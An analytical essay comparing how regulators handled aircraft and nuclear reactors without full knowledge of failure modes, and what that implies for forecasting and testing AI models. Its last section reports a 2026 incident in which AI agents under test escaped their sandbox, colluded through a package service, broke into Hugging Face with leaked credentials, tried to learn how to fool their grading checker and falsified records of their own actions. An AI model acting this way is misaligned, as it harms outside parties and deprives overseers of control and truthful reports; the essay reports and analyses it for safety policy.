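Unlike the 787, the 737 MAX was officially a modest update. The FAA certified it in 2017 as a new version of the 737, which it had first approved in 1967. The MAX's engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and sat higher and further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down by moving the tail. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time. False sensor readings repeatedly triggered it on two aircraft, one in October 2018 and the other in March 2019, and both crashed, killing 346 people in total.

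The rule that no single failure may be catastrophic should have prevented this design. But Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise and correct the problem within seconds, so it did not classify a false activation as catastrophic. Late in development, Boeing also gave the software much more power over the tail, and FAA engineers did not fully understand the change. The calculations depended on Boeing's incorrect classification of the failure.

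Boeing's own employees did much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. The FAA has long delegated such tasks because it lacks the staff and detailed knowledge to check everything itself. Under its Organization Designation Authorization programme, a manufacturer's staff can make findings on the agency's behalf. But Boeing had promised airlines that 737 pilots could switch to the MAX without expensive simulator training, which gave it a strong commercial reason to present every change as minor. Congress tightened the law in 2020, and the FAA's 2024 guidance puts more emphasis on documenting failure modes and the time pilots take to respond to them.

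Downer points out that regulators can demand more scrutiny of a new design than of a "light modification", but can never define a light modification exactly. He thinks the safety of jetliners has depended on manufacturers whose managers were willing to make expensive choices that no rule could force on them. He regards the MAX crashes as avoidable, unlike rational accidents, and took the same view of an accident in January 2024, when a panel that filled an unused doorway blew out of another MAX, apparently because bolts were missing. He suspects that Boeing has gradually lost the culture that made its aircraft safe, a loss that a regulator who checks only paperwork could easily miss.

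### Whether AI developers could keep designs stable

Regulators did rely on experience that carried over from one jetliner design to the next, which in one respect supports the objection that AI lacks stable design parameters. But manufacturers chose to keep their designs similar, turning down promising innovations. Regulators encouraged this by examining new designs more closely, and airlines liked familiar aircraft because flying them saved money on pilot training. If AI models lack stable designs, this is partly because developers keep changing them.

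An AI developer could keep the structure of its models and its training method fixed, make each model only slightly larger than the last, and wait for a long service record before releasing the next. A model used by 100 million people for ten minutes a day would accumulate a billion hours of use in about two months, while a fleet of 5,000 airliners, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need about 67 years.

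These hours would be good evidence about random mistakes in ordinary use, if someone noticed and reported them, but poor evidence about deliberate misuse, because attackers search for the rare input that works and then repeat it. Some harms, such as help with a biological weapon, might also come to light long after the conversation that caused them. Aviation could learn from the Comet because the losses, though terrible, were limited to the people on board, whereas Carpenter and Ezell warn that society may not recover from the worst AI failures.

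Small steps might not keep successive AI models similar enough either. A new version of the 737 still has to do what the old one did, and engineers know roughly which parts have changed. A model with more training may have abilities its predecessor lacked, even if the developer used the same method, so the old model's good record would be little evidence that the new abilities are safe.

AI developers would also lose more by keeping their designs stable than aircraft manufacturers did. A manufacturer that postponed composite wings gave up fuel savings but could still sell aircraft that did the same job. AI developers compete largely on what their newest models can do, so a company that waited alone would probably lose customers to one that did not. There are few jetliner manufacturers, and the FAA and its European counterpart align their rules, partly because manufacturers ask them to. Most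 AI developers have no comparable regulator to hold their rivals to the same pace.

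## How early nuclear reactors were licensed without a service record

In the 1950s, reactor regulators lacked the long service record and slowly changing designs that aviation relied on, but they still wrote conservative rules. In the worst accident at an American power plant, those rules kept nearly all the radioactive material inside the building, even though the accident started in a way regulators had not planned for.

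### Few reactors, many designs, rapid growth

A 1954 law gave the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) the job of both promoting and regulating civilian reactors. According to the official account, *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010), engineers were unsure how radiation would change the materials in a reactor, how long steel would last under stress there, how water would react with uranium and aluminium, and how to limit people's exposure after a large accident. No type of reactor had emerged as the best, so the AEC subsidised several. Its staff judged each application separately because the technology was too new for universal standards. In 1956 C. Rogers McCullough, who chaired the AEC's panel of outside safety advisers, told Congress that deciding whether the hazard was low enough was "a matter of competent judgment".

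In 1956 a group of companies led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder reactor, a type that makes more fuel than it uses, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The Atomic Energy Commission's safety advisers reported that they did not have enough information to say it could run there without danger to the public. The commission granted a construction permit by three votes to one, on condition that the group settle the doubts before it operated the plant. In 1966 a loose piece of zirconium blocked the reactor's coolant flow, and some of the fuel melted. The piece came from a liner that engineers had added late in the design as a safety measure.

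Reactor size also increased much faster than operating experience. In 1963 a New Jersey utility ordered Oyster Creek, a 515-megawatt (electric) plant. By the time it started running in 1969, the AEC had issued construction permits for 38 larger units, 28 of them between 800 and 1,100 megawatts. When manufacturers began selling plants of this size, they had operating experience only with units of about 200 megawatts or less. Between 1965 and 1970 the AEC's licensing and inspection work grew by about 600%, while its regulatory staff grew by about 50%.

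Reactors have never built up a service record large enough to show that severe accidents are very rare. Downer (2017), in *The Aviation Paradox*, points out that only about 400 reactors were operating worldwide before the Fukushima accident of 2011. They belonged to several types and generations, and builders adapted even similar plants to local earthquake and flood risks. By a rule of thumb from aircraft testing, regulators would need about 60,000 reactor-years without a severe accident to be 95% confident that such accidents happen less than once in 20,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). That would take 400 reactors 150 years, and the result would mean little unless the reactors were alike.

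### The exclusion distance

In 1950, before any nuclear power plant existed, an AEC committee chaired by the physicist Edward Teller proposed a rule based on distance. Nobody was to live within R miles of a reactor, where

R = 0.01 × √P

and P is the reactor's heat output in kilowatts. A reactor that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat, enough for about 1,000 megawatts of electricity, has a P of 3,000,000. The square root is about 1,732, so the exclusion distance is about 17 miles. The circle covers some 940 square miles, a little less than Luxembourg. A reactor with a fifth of the power would need about 7.7 miles.

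The committee could write this rule because the radioactive material in a working core increases roughly in line with the reactor's power, and material that escapes thins out as it spreads. The formula allows 10,000 kilowatts per square mile of R². To choose that number, the committee needed to know roughly how much radioactive material a core contains, how the wind carries it and what radiation dose is dangerous, but not how an accident would begin or how often one would happen.

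This limit is based on the worst possible consequences instead of a list of failures. The same distance protects people from a broken pipe, a careless operator or a saboteur, because none of them can release more than the core contains. Such a limit is useful even when people cannot list the possible events, a situation Carpenter and Ezell call deep ambiguity. But regulators have to be able to calculate the worst case. For an AI model, the equivalent would be an upper limit on the damage it could do if every safeguard failed. Developers can count the arithmetic operations used to train a model, much as engineers can measure a reactor's heat, but nobody has a formula that converts that count into a maximum amount of harm.

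The worst case was uncertain even for reactors. When Congress agreed in 1957 to insure reactor owners against claims beyond what private insurers would cover, the AEC objected to a fixed ceiling because nobody had a reliable way to estimate the damage an accident could cause. Senator Clinton Anderson settled on $500 million, which Walker and Wellock call a rather arbitrary choice.

Scientists also did not know how much harm low doses of radiation caused. A US committee recommended the first numerical limit for workers in 1934, when experts believed that doses below it were generally harmless. By 1948 its successor had halved the limit and abandoned the idea of a harmless dose. Experts could lower the limit without knowing the exact risk because they were confident that less radiation was safer, just as steamboat inspectors were confident that lower pressure was safer.

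Utilities wanted plants near their customers, and an exclusion distance of 17 miles would have ruled out most of the sites they preferred. That is also farther than the 10 miles within which American plants now have to plan for evacuation, an area that may contain towns.

### Site criteria and containment buildings

In 1962 the AEC replaced the formula with site criteria, under which each applicant calculated the distances for its own plant. People who commented on the draft criteria objected that any limits would be partly arbitrary and that there was too little experimental data to support them, according to a paper in the archive of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over regulation from the AEC in 1975. The AEC's safety advisers had raised a similar objection in a letter, also held by the NRC, which said that nobody had reviewed the data critically enough to put numbers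 in a formal regulation.

The AEC published the criteria anyway, saying that experience with plants already licensed should later give a firmer basis for weighing safety equipment against distance. It also expected novel, unproven reactors to go on more isolated sites. NRC papers show that the degree of isolation was to depend on how uncertain engineers were about the reactor's behaviour. A regulator can apply such a rule to a design that has no record, because the required safety margin increases with uncertainty.

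Applicants had to start from what the AEC called the maximum credible accident. The AEC assumed that all the radioactive gases such as xenon, and half the radioactive iodine, had escaped from the fuel into the containment building. These fractions represented a major meltdown, whatever its cause. A person who stayed at the edge of the exclusion area for the next two hours was to receive no more than 25 rem (a unit of radiation's effect on the body), five times the average annual limit for a radiation worker.

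Exclusion distances could be short because a sealed containment building surrounded the reactor. A siting paper in the NRC archive explained that builders were putting containment around power reactors because adequate exclusion distances were not feasible. The paper suggested a vessel with a safety factor of four against pressure, but acknowledged that this was not strictly equivalent to distance.

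To decide how strong the containment building had to be, engineers chose a design basis accident, one that a reactor must be able to withstand and that stands for a whole class of accidents. Most American reactors used ordinary water under high pressure to carry heat from the core. If a pipe broke, much of this water would flash into steam and push outwards on the building. Designers assumed that the largest pipe had broken. According to *Book Review*, a LessWrong essay on Wellock's history *Safe Enough?*, they also assumed that the plant had lost outside power and that its most critical active part, such as a pump or generator, had failed. In effect, this forced them to install a backup for everything. Regulators eventually required plants to withstand more than a dozen design basis accidents, including power surges and a sudden loss of the water that feeds the steam generators.

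Engineers could calculate the peak pressure in a reactor building during a chosen accident without a service record, using the volume and temperature of the water and the size of the building. But designing for that pressure protected people only if the chosen accident was at least as bad as the other possible ones, so regulators had to make some judgement about possible failures, though they did not need a complete list.

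That judgement became doubtful as reactors grew. A core keeps producing heat from radioactive decay after shutdown, and a bigger core produces more, but manufacturers did not enlarge containment buildings in proportion. In October 1967 a task force led by the reactor expert William Ergen reported that a loss of coolant could breach the containment if the emergency cooling system also failed. Molten fuel might melt through the concrete floor, which engineers called the China syndrome, or react with water and cause a steam explosion. Wellock says in E&E News' *NRC historian details ‘safe enough’ reactor debate* that concerns about the China syndrome "consumed the agency" for years.

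Until 1967, the AEC regarded containment as an independent last barrier that would hold even if everything else went wrong. After that, public safety depended much more on preventing one particular failure, and therefore on whether the emergency cooling worked.

### Pessimistic calculations of emergency cooling

The AEC had little evidence that emergency cooling would work. Engineers had planned a reactor in Idaho to test it since the early 1960s, but the project fell years behind after the AEC moved money from it to breeder reactors. In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers ran smaller preliminary tests with an electrically heated core 9 inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor. They let the cooling water escape and then injected emergency water. Steam pressure blocked the flow, and about 90% of the emergency water ran out through the break without reaching the core.

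The result showed that the AEC's methods of predicting an accident were unreliable, but it did not prove that real systems would fail, because the model differed from a real reactor in many ways. The agency at first tried to keep the tests quiet. In June 1971 it issued interim rules that in effect limited how much heat reactors could generate, and some plants had to reduce their power. Public hearings in 1972 and 1973 took 135 days and produced more than 22,000 pages of transcript, much of it showing disagreement among the AEC's own experts.

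Under the final rule, the metal tubes that hold the fuel had to stay below 2,200°F throughout a loss of coolant, because hotter tubes could become brittle and shatter when cold water reached them. The AEC also required applicants to calculate the temperature with a deliberately pessimistic method. Applicants had to assume, for example, that the reactor had been running at 102% of its licensed power and that decay heat was 20% higher than the standard estimate.

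Each assumption worked like a small safety factor. The AEC needed to know the temperature at which the tubes became dangerous and which way to err on each uncertain quantity, but not exactly how water and steam would move through a damaged core.

For about 15 years, a conservative rule took the place of measurements that nobody had yet made. In 1988, after many more experiments, the NRC also allowed applicants to use realistic calculations if they stated the uncertainty and showed that the reactor would very probably stay within the limits. Utilities could then use some of the old margin to run their reactors at higher power.

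### The Reactor Safety Study

In 1972 the AEC asked Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, to estimate how likely a severe accident was. The NRC published his team's Reactor Safety Study in October 1975 and describes it in a timeline as the first full-scale probabilistic risk assessment. Like aircraft manufacturers, the team multiplied the probabilities of the failures in each combination, then added the results for every path to a meltdown it had listed.

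Rasmussen's team estimated that a core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years. They concluded that the risk to the public was very small compared with the risk from fires, dam failures or plane crashes. Critics replied that the team had missed many of the ways an accident could happen. Guerra and Khlaaf, in a report for the AI Now Institute, consider the study a fundamental advance because it made engineers look beyond the design basis accidents. But they add that its data on equipment reliability were uncertain and that it overlooked causes such as earthquakes and ageing equipment.

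A fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama showed how easily one cause could defeat several backups. In March 1975 a technician using a lighted candle to look for air leaks set fire to the insulation on electrical cables that served the control room and the safety systems. The fire burned for more than seven hours and nearly disabled the safety equipment of one of the two affected reactors. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary of the Reactor Safety Study.

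### Three Mile Island

Two months later, on 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. The control panel did not show clearly what was happening. The emergency cooling started as designed, but the operators did not realise the reactor was losing coolant and reduced the emergency flow to a trickle. About half the core melted.

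Regulators and manufacturers had assumed that the most likely cause of a serious accident was a break in a large pipe. They had given much less attention to small failures made worse by human error. Similar malfunctions had occurred at other plants, but nobody had collected the reports and passed on the lesson. Rasmussen's team had found that small leaks and routine upsets contributed more to the risk of a meltdown than large breaks did. Their method could identify a neglected danger even though its probabilities were rough. The NRC, however, had not changed its priorities in time.

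The containment building held. The reactor contained 66 million curies of radioactive iodine-131, and fewer than 20 curies escaped. Researchers who followed the local population for two decades found no increase in cancer that they could attribute to the accident. On the first afternoon, hydrogen from the damaged fuel burned inside the building on a scale its designers had not expected. The burn raised the pressure to about 28 psi, but the building was designed for about 60. Hansson describes this side effect of safety factors. A margin against one accident also protected people from another, because both put pressure on the same walls.

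The 1986 Chernobyl accident in the Soviet Union shows what could happen without such a barrier. The reactor had no containment building, and an explosion spread radioactive material across much of Europe. The comparison is only rough, because operators had turned off safety systems for a test and the design was very different from American ones.

After Three Mile Island, the NRC tightened operator training, stationed more inspectors at plants and studied small leaks. It also required evacuation plans, and the industry founded an organization through which companies review one another's plants.

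### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut off outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and emergency generators started as planned. The operator, Tokyo Electric Power, had prepared the site for a tsunami of 5.7 metres, but the tsunami that day reached about 14 metres. It flooded the plant and disabled all but one of the generators, most of which were in basements. Three reactors melted down, hydrogen explosions wrecked several buildings, and large amounts of radioactive material escaped.

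Downer gives Fukushima as an example of an assessment that depended on wrong beliefs about tsunamis and about the independence of the backup generators. There were enough generators to cope with random breakdowns, but they were in similar places, so one flood could reach them all. The assessment also used a fixed limit for the height of a tsunami, which was much too low. In 2008 the plant operator's own engineers had calculated that a wave could reach 15.7 metres, but the company did not act on the figure. Because a conservative rule depends on an estimate of where harm begins, regulators have to revise the limit when that estimate changes.

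Downer suggests studying the consequences of the worst accidents again, as the AEC did in 1957. He says the 1975 study ended this practice by presenting major accidents as too improbable to consider. He notes that American fallout models at the time of Fukushima reached only 50 miles, and that operators still build several reactors on one site, where an accident at one can endanger the others. He overstates what happened in 1975, since Rasmussen's team also estimated illness and deaths, and the NRC has required evacuation planning since Three Mile Island. But his suggestion resembles the reasoning behind the exclusion distance.

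### Promised and actual accident rates

Downer reports the physicist M. V. Ramana's estimate of about one serious accident per 3,000 reactor-years. That is nearly seven times the rate Rasmussen's team predicted and more than three times the NRC's later target of one in 10,000.

The accident rate depends on what counts as an accident. Reactors worldwide had run for roughly 14,500 reactor-years by March 2011. Counting Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and each of the three Fukushima reactors gives five accidents, or one per 2,900 reactor-years. Counting Fukushima once gives one per 4,800. Downer also cites a range of one per 1,300 to one per 3,600 from Taebi and colleagues. Over the same 14,500 reactor-years, a rate of one per 1,300 would require about eleven accidents, presumably including smaller fuel melts in early reactors.

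Even the most favourable of these counts is hard to reconcile with the 1975 estimate. If meltdowns happened independently, at an average rate of one per 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of three or more in 14,500 reactor-years would be about 4%. Defenders of the estimate could answer that Rasmussen's team studied American designs, so Chernobyl is irrelevant. Nuclear experts made similar arguments after Chernobyl and Fukushima. Downer replies that if accidents at other designs do not count, accident-free years at those designs cannot count as evidence of safety either.

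The comparison with early reactors is stronger evidence against predicting accident rates than against conservative rules, because the NRC did not depend on predictions alone. Walker and Wellock report that in the 1980s the agency's estimates for core melting could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. The agency still relied mainly on layers of backup systems. In 1997 the commissioners required a spray system inside the containment building of a new Westinghouse design, even though calculations indicated the plant was safe enough without it.

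### Reactors that do not use ordinary water

The AEC and the NRC wrote most of their detailed rules for reactors cooled by ordinary water. The NRC's general design criteria include separate requirements for replacing lost coolant, emergency core cooling and removing heat from the containment building. The 2,200°F limit applies to a particular kind of fuel inside zirconium tubes.

These rules fit other designs badly. Liquid sodium, which cooled the Detroit reactor, stays near atmospheric pressure, so a broken pipe doesn't release a burst of steam. But sodium burns in air and reacts violently with water, so pouring water on the core would make matters worse. In some molten-salt reactors the fuel is already liquid, so a rule against melting it makes no sense. Some gas-cooled reactors use fuel particles with tough coatings that hold in most of the radioactive material, and their designers argue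 that these coatings do part of the job of a containment building.

By contrast, the 1950 exclusion distance would apply to any of these reactors, since it depends only on power. It would be crude, because the fraction of material that could escape varies by design, but the AEC could have used it as soon as someone proposed a new type. A rule based closely on how one design fails is less useful for other designs.

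The NRC has handled new designs much as the FAA handled unusual aircraft, by adapting its requirements to each application. In December 2023 it approved construction of Hermes, a small test reactor in Tennessee cooled by molten salt. Manufacturers hope to build small modular reactors largely in factories. Guerra and Khlaaf count 62 of these reactors still at the design stage and five in operation.

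Congress told the NRC in 2019 to write a rule that would work for any type of reactor. The agency proposed that rule, Part 53, in October 2024. It set safety results for applicants to meet instead of prescribing equipment, and it relied more on probabilistic risk assessment. In May 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14300 told the NRC to revise its regulations as a whole and finish by November 2026. By July 2026 the NRC had proposed amending both Part 53 and the older rules. The proposal would let some construction begin as soon as the agency accepts an application for review, and would add definitions of the events a reactor's design must cover and those it need not.

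People who study the agency disagree about the effect of these changes. Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, in *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation*, find gains in efficiency but warn that poorly targeted reforms could damage public confidence. Guerra and Khlaaf are more critical, arguing that the government is weakening the regulator's independence and pressing it to reconsider long-established principles on radiation without tested replacements.

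The July proposal calls for "determinate and data-backed thresholds" in safety assessments. Such thresholds are easier to set for water-cooled reactors, which have operated for decades, than for types that have barely run. Most of the data for those types would have to come from tests and calculations. Engineers relied on the same kind of evidence when they misjudged the Comet's cabin, and Downer thinks it cannot establish very low accident rates. In 1962, the AEC responded to this problem by putting little-tried reactors further from people.

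## What can be known about an AI model before and after training

Regulators of boilers, aircraft and reactors knew less when they wrote their rules than the objection assumes. The objection also claims that AI developers cannot predict what a model will be able to do or list the ways it may fail. Developers can predict one property of a model quite precisely before they train it, but that property is an average, and a regulator usually needs to know about a particular ability.

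### Scaling laws

While a language model trains, it gives a probability to every possible next word fragment. Its error, which researchers call the loss, is larger when it gave a lower probability to the fragment that came next. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that the average loss falls along a smooth curve as developers increase the size of the model, the amount of text or the training compute. Some of these curves held over more than a ten-million-fold increase.

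Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, a Google laboratory, trained more than 400 models to refine the relationship. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), they gave the loss as

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

where N is the number of weights in the model and D is the number of word fragments in its training text. E is the error that would remain with unlimited weights and text, and the other letters are constants that they fitted to their results. With their constants (E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28), a model with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion fragments should have a loss of about 1.94. If a developer multiplies both numbers by ten, training takes about a hundred times as much compute, and the loss should fall to about 1.81.

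Researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI, reported in 2024 that the published constants fitted DeepMind's data poorly, so the formula is less exact than it looks. Developers still rely on such curves. According to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from small models trained with a thousandth to a ten-thousandth of the compute.

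A loss of 1.94 means that the model typically gives the correct next fragment a probability of about 14%, and a loss of 1.81 means about 16%. Nobody can tell from those two figures whether the larger model can find a flaw in a web server. The loss is an average over trillions of fragments, most of them ordinary prose, and only a tiny share concern computer security. A model could improve greatly on that share without visibly changing the average. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 describes an unexpected change on a test of whether models judge a bet by its odds rather than its result. Larger models had done worse than smaller ones, but GPT-4 did well.

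### The dispute over emergent abilities

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. In one of their examples, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on three-digit addition and subtraction until they reached about 13 billion weights, and then the scores rose sharply.

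Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps came from how researchers scored the tests. If an answer has five parts and the scorer gives credit only when all five are right, a model that gets each part right independently with probability p gets the whole answer right with probability p^5. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.95, the score rises from 3% to 33% to 77%. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit instead, most of the jumps became gradual improvements. They also produced apparent jumps in image-recognition models by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

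The mathematics is sound, but it is less reassuring to a regulator than it might seem, because many harms also require every step to succeed. If a cyberattack has 20 steps and a model completes each one with probability 0.8, the whole attack succeeds about 1% of the time. At 0.95 per step it succeeds 36% of the time, and at 0.99, 82%. A regulator who tracked the separate steps could have predicted this rise, but only if somebody had identified and tested those steps.

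Some jumps also remain when researchers change the scoring rule. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues reported in 2024 that on certain tasks performance stayed near chance until a model's loss fell below a particular level, even on smooth measures. The remaining claim is therefore narrower than Wei's. Abilities often improve gradually when measured finely enough, but researchers can only measure abilities they have already thought of.

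### Forecasting abilities from trends

David Owen of Epoch AI tested the accuracy of such forecasts in *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024). He fitted curves to the scores of smaller models on a large collection of tasks and extrapolated them to models with ten times the compute. The average error was about 6 percentage points when he forecast the average score across all tasks, and 18 points when he forecast scores on individual tasks.

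Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one scale, has risen steadily in recent times. The best score went from 150 with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year, and Epoch's own estimates of the recent trend are 14 to 15 points a year. But the rate has changed before. *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reported that the best scores rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. The index also has the same weakness as the average loss, since a sharp gain in one dangerous skill may barely move an average of many tests.

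Other researchers measure a model by the length of the tasks it can complete, based on how long a skilled person would take. Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, found in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) that this time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a similar method for hacking tasks, measuring the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports that the institute's estimate of the doubling time fell from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026. Two new models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then substantially exceeded both trends.

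The institute does not present its curve as a forecast, and it could not say whether the two models were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. Its tests had also become too easy. Only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. The direction of the trend was much clearer than its speed. AISI's estimate of the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5 months when the institute left out any single earlier model, and METR's results for software tasks implied 4.2 months.

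How fast the time horizon grows determines how long a conservative rule's safety margin lasts. Suppose regulators thought a model became dangerous once it could reliably carry out attacks that take an expert 40 hours, and set the limit at 8 hours, a safety factor of 5. If the time horizon doubled every 8 months, the best models would go from the limit to the danger point in about 19 months. If it doubled every 4.7 months, they would get there in about 11 months. Developers often discover what a model can do only after training it, so a single unexpectedly able model could pass both points before anyone had tested it.

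### Scaffolding, budgets and versions

A boiler plate has the same thickness whoever measures it, but a model's test score depends partly on the scaffolding, the software around the model. ARC Prize, a foundation that runs reasoning tests, uses unfamiliar puzzle games in its ARC-AGI-3 test. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for Astra from the same day. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard scaffolding, which lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% with scaffolding that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next and condensed long conversations, so that it could reuse earlier work. The second run cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the first.

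TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* (a harness is scaffolding) adds that Astra scored 96.7% with the second scaffolding even when ARC Prize set its reasoning effort to none. That is 34 points more than it scored at maximum effort with the standard scaffolding. News outlets, including TNW, had compared Astra's 99.9% with a score of 7.8% for OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, although ARC Prize had tested Sol with the standard scaffolding. Sol gained from better scaffolding too. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the official leaderboard. Sol completed all six levels when OpenAI turned on the two settings, which retain reasoning and condense conversations.

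Test results also depend on the computing budget. The AI Security Institute limits each of its shorter hacking tasks to 2.5 million tokens (word fragments that the model reads or writes) to keep results comparable over time, but acknowledges that this understates what the models can do. Without the limit, the newest models succeeded so often that the institute could not calculate a time horizon. In its larger simulated networks, it allowed up to 100 million tokens and thought performance would probably keep improving beyond that.

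A model's name may not identify the version that evaluators tested. The institute first tested one version of Mythos Preview and later received a newer one, which became the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated attacks on company networks. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* traces part of a public argument to this change, since the earlier version was close to GPT-5.5 in hacking ability and the later one was much better. Some commentators also relied on tests where Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both scored near the maximum, which concealed the difference.

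Regulators could try to allow for this by applying a safety factor to test scores. They would have to choose its size without knowing what scaffolding people will build later, and the two ARC-AGI-3 results suggest that one factor would not suit every model. OpenAI's settings roughly tripled Sol's score, while the better scaffolding raised Astra's by a factor of about 1.6, partly because scores cannot exceed 100%.

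### Reasoning from tests to new situations

Stanovsky and Keydar, of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, and their colleagues argue in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) that a safety test is useful only if a causal theory connects its result to future behaviour. If a car protects its passengers in a crash at 50 km/h, engineers can infer from the laws of motion that it will do so at 30 km/h, because a slower crash involves less force. Researchers have no comparable theory for deep learning, the method behind current AI models.

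Stanovsky and colleagues imagine a talking toy for children that passes a regulator's test of whether it refuses dangerous requests. But all the dangerous requests in the test happened to contain the word "help", and the toy learned to refuse only those. It would answer a child who asked for bomb-making instructions without using that word. The researchers conclude that no test of such a model, however large, can show how it will behave on new requests, and they recommend that humans approve decisions in high-risk uses.

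The steamboat rules suggest that Stanovsky and colleagues' requirement is too strict, and they themselves say that a causal theory need not be complete. But steamboat inspectors could at least generalise from one pressure test to any lower pressure. Nobody can similarly rank requests to a chatbot by how likely they are to make it fail. According to *Bounding the Black Box*, small changes to the form of a harmful request that preserve its meaning cause leading language models to switch between refusing and complying 5% to 20% of the time.

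Gadi Perl, who co-wrote that paper, also co-wrote *Beyond Benchmarks*, which tries to solve the problem statistically. A public authority would first choose an acceptable failure rate and the range of inputs to which it applies. An auditor would then draw random inputs from that range, vary them slightly and calculate an upper limit on the model's true failure rate. The auditor would not need to understand how the model works. On networks of 300 artificial neurons, which are small enough for an exact calculation, the method's estimates were within 1% of the right answer.

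The auditor's confidence depends on the number of samples. By Hoeffding's inequality, the statistical rule that the paper uses, the measured average of n independent results, each between 0 and 1, differs from the true average by more than t with a probability of at most

2 × e^(−2nt²)

An auditor needs about 18,000 samples to be 95% sure that the measured rate is within one percentage point of the true rate, and about 184 million to be as sure that it is within one hundredth of a percentage point. The method treats failures as random, as aviation does with worn parts, and does not cover people who search for inputs that cause harm. Part of it assumes that the model's confidence scores follow a bell curve, and the paper gives misspelled text in language models as a case where this assumption can fail.

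In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Erik Jones and colleagues measured how likely a model was to give a harmful answer to each of a modest number of test questions. They used the highest of these probabilities to predict the highest one in a much larger set of questions. Their forecasts worked for sets up to a thousand times larger. This makes rare failures easier to estimate if the questions people later ask resemble those in the test.

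### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An agent is a model that uses software tools to work on a task over many steps. To test how well two models could exploit security flaws, OpenAI turned off the safeguards that normally block such work. It ran each agent in a sandbox, an environment separate from the internet and from the company's other systems. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, and the research model did most of the damage.

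The sandbox was not completely sealed, because agents need to install software and OpenAI gave them access to an internal service that stored approved packages. The company assumed that agents could use the service only for this purpose, and that agents working on separate tasks would not interact. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, both assumptions had already failed in May. During training, an agent that could not get a file it needed left a note in the package service asking whether any other agent had it. Others found such notes and used the service to exchange requests. By 26 May some agents had reached the internet through the service, and an internal team noticed.

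In late June, agents in a hacking test took control of the service. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. The service crashed on 4 July. OpenAI took it offline, fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed testing on 7 July. The managers in charge of incident response did not realise that the agents had been communicating.

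The next day agents found another way to leave messages, and then a way to reach the internet through a previously unknown flaw in the service. Over the following days they used login details that other people had accidentally made public to get into parts of Hugging Face's working systems, where they copied four private collections of code. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI linked it to its own agents four days later.

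OpenAI asked outside researchers to examine the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had used the main message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 took part in the attack. Many had tasks that nobody could complete. According to OpenAI's records, 198 of the 898 tasks in the test had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

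The two reports explain the attack somewhat differently. OpenAI describes agents that looked for the answers online instead of doing the work. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the answer to any task, but assumed in their written reasoning that an automatic checker would reject answers obtained by cheating. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the checker worked. OpenAI had apparently never built the part that would reject such answers, so the agents could have submitted them and passed. Agents also researched ways to alter the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the records the investigators evaluated contained small falsifications.

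This outside review is better evidence than a company's account of itself, but it had limits. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI tools, which they describe as often unreliable, to read more than a thousand long records. OpenAI set the period they could study and could remove confidential material, though the researchers say it removed nothing else important to their conclusions. The events of May were outside the review's scope, so the account of them comes only from OpenAI.

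### Whether anyone had listed the failure

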